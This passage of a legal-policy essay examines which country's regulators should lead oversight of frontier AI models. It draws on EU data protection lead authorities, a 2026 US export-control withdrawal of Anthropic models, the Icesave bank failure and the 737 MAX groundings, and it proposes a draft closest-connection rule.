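The EU's data protection law comes closer to home-state control. If a company operates in several member states, the authority where it has its main establishment takes the lead. That is normally its central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides how and why the company uses personal data. Other authorities can object to the lead authority's draft, and if they can't agree, a board of all the national authorities makes a binding decision. In an emergency, any national authority can take measures on its own territory for up to three months.

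Ireland is the lead authority for many American technology companies, including Meta and Google. Critics have long called it slow and lenient, and the WhatsApp case gives them some support. In December 2020 the Irish authority proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for failing to tell people clearly how it used their data. Several other authorities objected, the board told Ireland to reconsider, and Ireland raised the fine to €225 million in 2021. The system corrected a lenient lead authority, but the investigation took nearly three years.

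A company can lack a lead authority. In January 2019 the French authority fined Google €50 million. It could act by itself because it found that Google's Irish office had no power to decide about the data use in question, and no other European office made those decisions. That same week, Google's Irish company took formal responsibility for European users' data, a change Google had announced the month before, and Ireland became the lead authority for later matters. OpenAI gained an Irish lead authority when it set up its European headquarters in Dublin during an Italian investigation of ChatGPT. The Italian authority then passed the remaining questions to Ireland.

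In the example, the developer serves the model from Ireland. If its Irish office only maintains the servers and makes no decisions about data processing, the German data protection authority would not have to defer to the Irish authority.

#### The withdrawal of June 2026

The United States recently acted as a home state, although no agreement had given it the lead. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, a Californian developer, withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards, and that Commerce sent an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a license for particular exports, so Commerce doesn't have to issue a new regulation that applies to everyone.

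This is the fastest form of home-state control. No other government had to agree, and foreign customers lost access along with American ones. Export rules also apply to American technology abroad, so a developer could not avoid them by hosting its model in Ireland. But they generally do not cover software that anyone can download, so they would be of little use once a developer had published its weights.

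LawAI, a research institute on AI law, criticized the government a week later for using powers that Congress had not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company. The FRONTIER Act responds to this with emergency orders that would require written reasons and allow a hearing and federal court review. These orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still restrict a model for other reasons. For example, Commerce could use export controls if it said it was worried about a foreign army obtaining the model.

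#### When the home state is lax

Banking shows a risk of relying on the home state's regulator. European rules allowed a bank to open branches in other countries while remaining mainly under its home supervisor. Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, used this arrangement to take online deposits from more than 300,000 people in Britain under the name Icesave. It failed in October 2008, and Iceland's deposit insurance fund could not cover the losses. The British and Dutch governments paid their own savers and spent years trying to recover the money. In 2013 the EFTA Court, an international court, held that Iceland had not broken the deposit insurance rules.

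A German hospital has no vote in California, just as savers in London had none in Iceland. If an AI developer's home state did little, three things could protect people abroad. A government can require developers to follow its rules if they sell there, as the EU does. Victims can sue under the law of the place of harm. The home state can count foreign victims in its law, as the FRONTIER Act does in its definition of catastrophe. Conditions on sales protect customers much better than bystanders. If the developer did not sell in Europe, the hospital could only sue and rely on whatever the American authorities chose to do.

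### A closest-connection rule for regulators

A rule for regulators could borrow the idea of a closest connection, with a presumption to make it predictable and an exception for people elsewhere. It might read:

> The state where a developer decides to release a frontier model leads the regulation of that model's safety. Regulators shall presume that the developer makes this decision in the state where its senior managers work. If the model causes or is about to cause serious harm in another state, that state may restrict the model on its territory and obtain any information the lead regulator holds. A developer that moves its senior managers to another state remains under its former lead regulator for two years.

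The release decision is the best starting point because, of the factors weighed in the earlier experiment, it had the strongest link to control of the risk. In the example, this rule points to California. In dealings with other countries, the United States as a whole would probably have to take the lead, because the Constitution bars states from making treaties and restricts their other agreements with foreign governments.

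#### Would developers move?

Research on banks suggests that companies respond selectively to differences in regulation. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) found in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* that banks moved funds from countries with stricter rules to countries with looser ones. Looser rules alone did not attract much money, and the effect was considerably stronger when the destination was a developed country with good protection for property and creditors.

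Bank funds are easier to move than researchers, so the study may overstate how readily an AI developer would relocate. It still suggests that a frontier developer, though unlikely to move its managers to a poor country with no AI law, might be tempted by a rich one that offered light regulation, capital and electricity. Google's change of legal arrangements in 2019 is a more relevant warning, because it took effect less than eight months after EU data protection law began to attach consequences to where decisions are made. The draft's reference to where senior managers actually work makes it harder to move only on paper, and the two-year delay stops a developer from changing regulators just before a risky release, but neither prevents a founder from starting a new company in the more lenient state.

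A home state may regulate leniently even if no company relocates. A government that leads the regulation of its most valuable company has reasons to go easy on it, and the harm may fall mostly abroad.

Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) explains why strict rules sometimes spread. A company can move its offices but not its customers, so a large market with strict rules can impose them on sellers everywhere, especially when making a separate version for that market is too expensive. This applies well to frontier models, because a separate version could require another training run. But the effect depends on the large market enforcing its own rules. If the EU accepted the draft rule, it would give up that influence except after serious harm, so it should probably refuse to apply the rule to the duties in its AI Act. Smaller countries have less to lose by accepting it, because developers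 could more easily abandon them.

#### Who settles disputes?

Two states could both claim to be the place of release. A developer might have its chief executive in California and the laboratory that built the model in London, and the presumption favors California until someone proves that people in London made the decision. A board or a court could settle such a dispute between EU members, and Congress or the federal courts could settle one between US states. Nobody could settle one between the United States and Britain unless both had agreed to a tribunal in advance.

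The exception would cause more disputes, since "serious harm" is vague. The American threshold of 50 deaths would make the exception almost useless to the hospital. The EU's list of serious incidents is a better starting point. Under it, Germany could act after a fatal outage. It might not be able to act after a break-in that only exposed patient records, unless the breach of data protection rights was serious enough.

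Aviation offers a precedent for letting a state facing danger act before it has persuaded the home regulator. Governments normally rely on the safety certificate from an aircraft's home regulator, but each can close its own airspace. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States, whose regulator had certified it. They did not have to prove the American regulator wrong first. The draft likewise lets the affected state judge the danger for itself, which means some restrictions will turn out to be unnecessary.

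#### Who could enforce it?

The lead regulator could easily enforce its orders, because the managers are within its reach, but the affected state would struggle to enforce its own. Germany could ground a Boeing at Frankfurt airport, but restricting the model "on its territory" would not stop an agent that runs on servers in Ireland for a customer in New York. Germany would need the American or Irish authorities to switch the agent off.

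The draft should therefore require the lead regulator to answer an urgent request from another state, perhaps within 24 hours, and to give reasons if it refuses. EU data protection authorities normally have up to a month to answer each other's requests, which is far too long for an attack in progress. The duty should also apply to states that host the model.

Officials in California will not apply German law, and no international court would have automatic power to make them respond. A treaty could require a response, but its main sanction would be for Germany to stop deferring and apply its own rules to everything the developer sells in Germany. That threat would be strong if EU countries made it together, but much weaker if it came from a country with few of the developer's customers.
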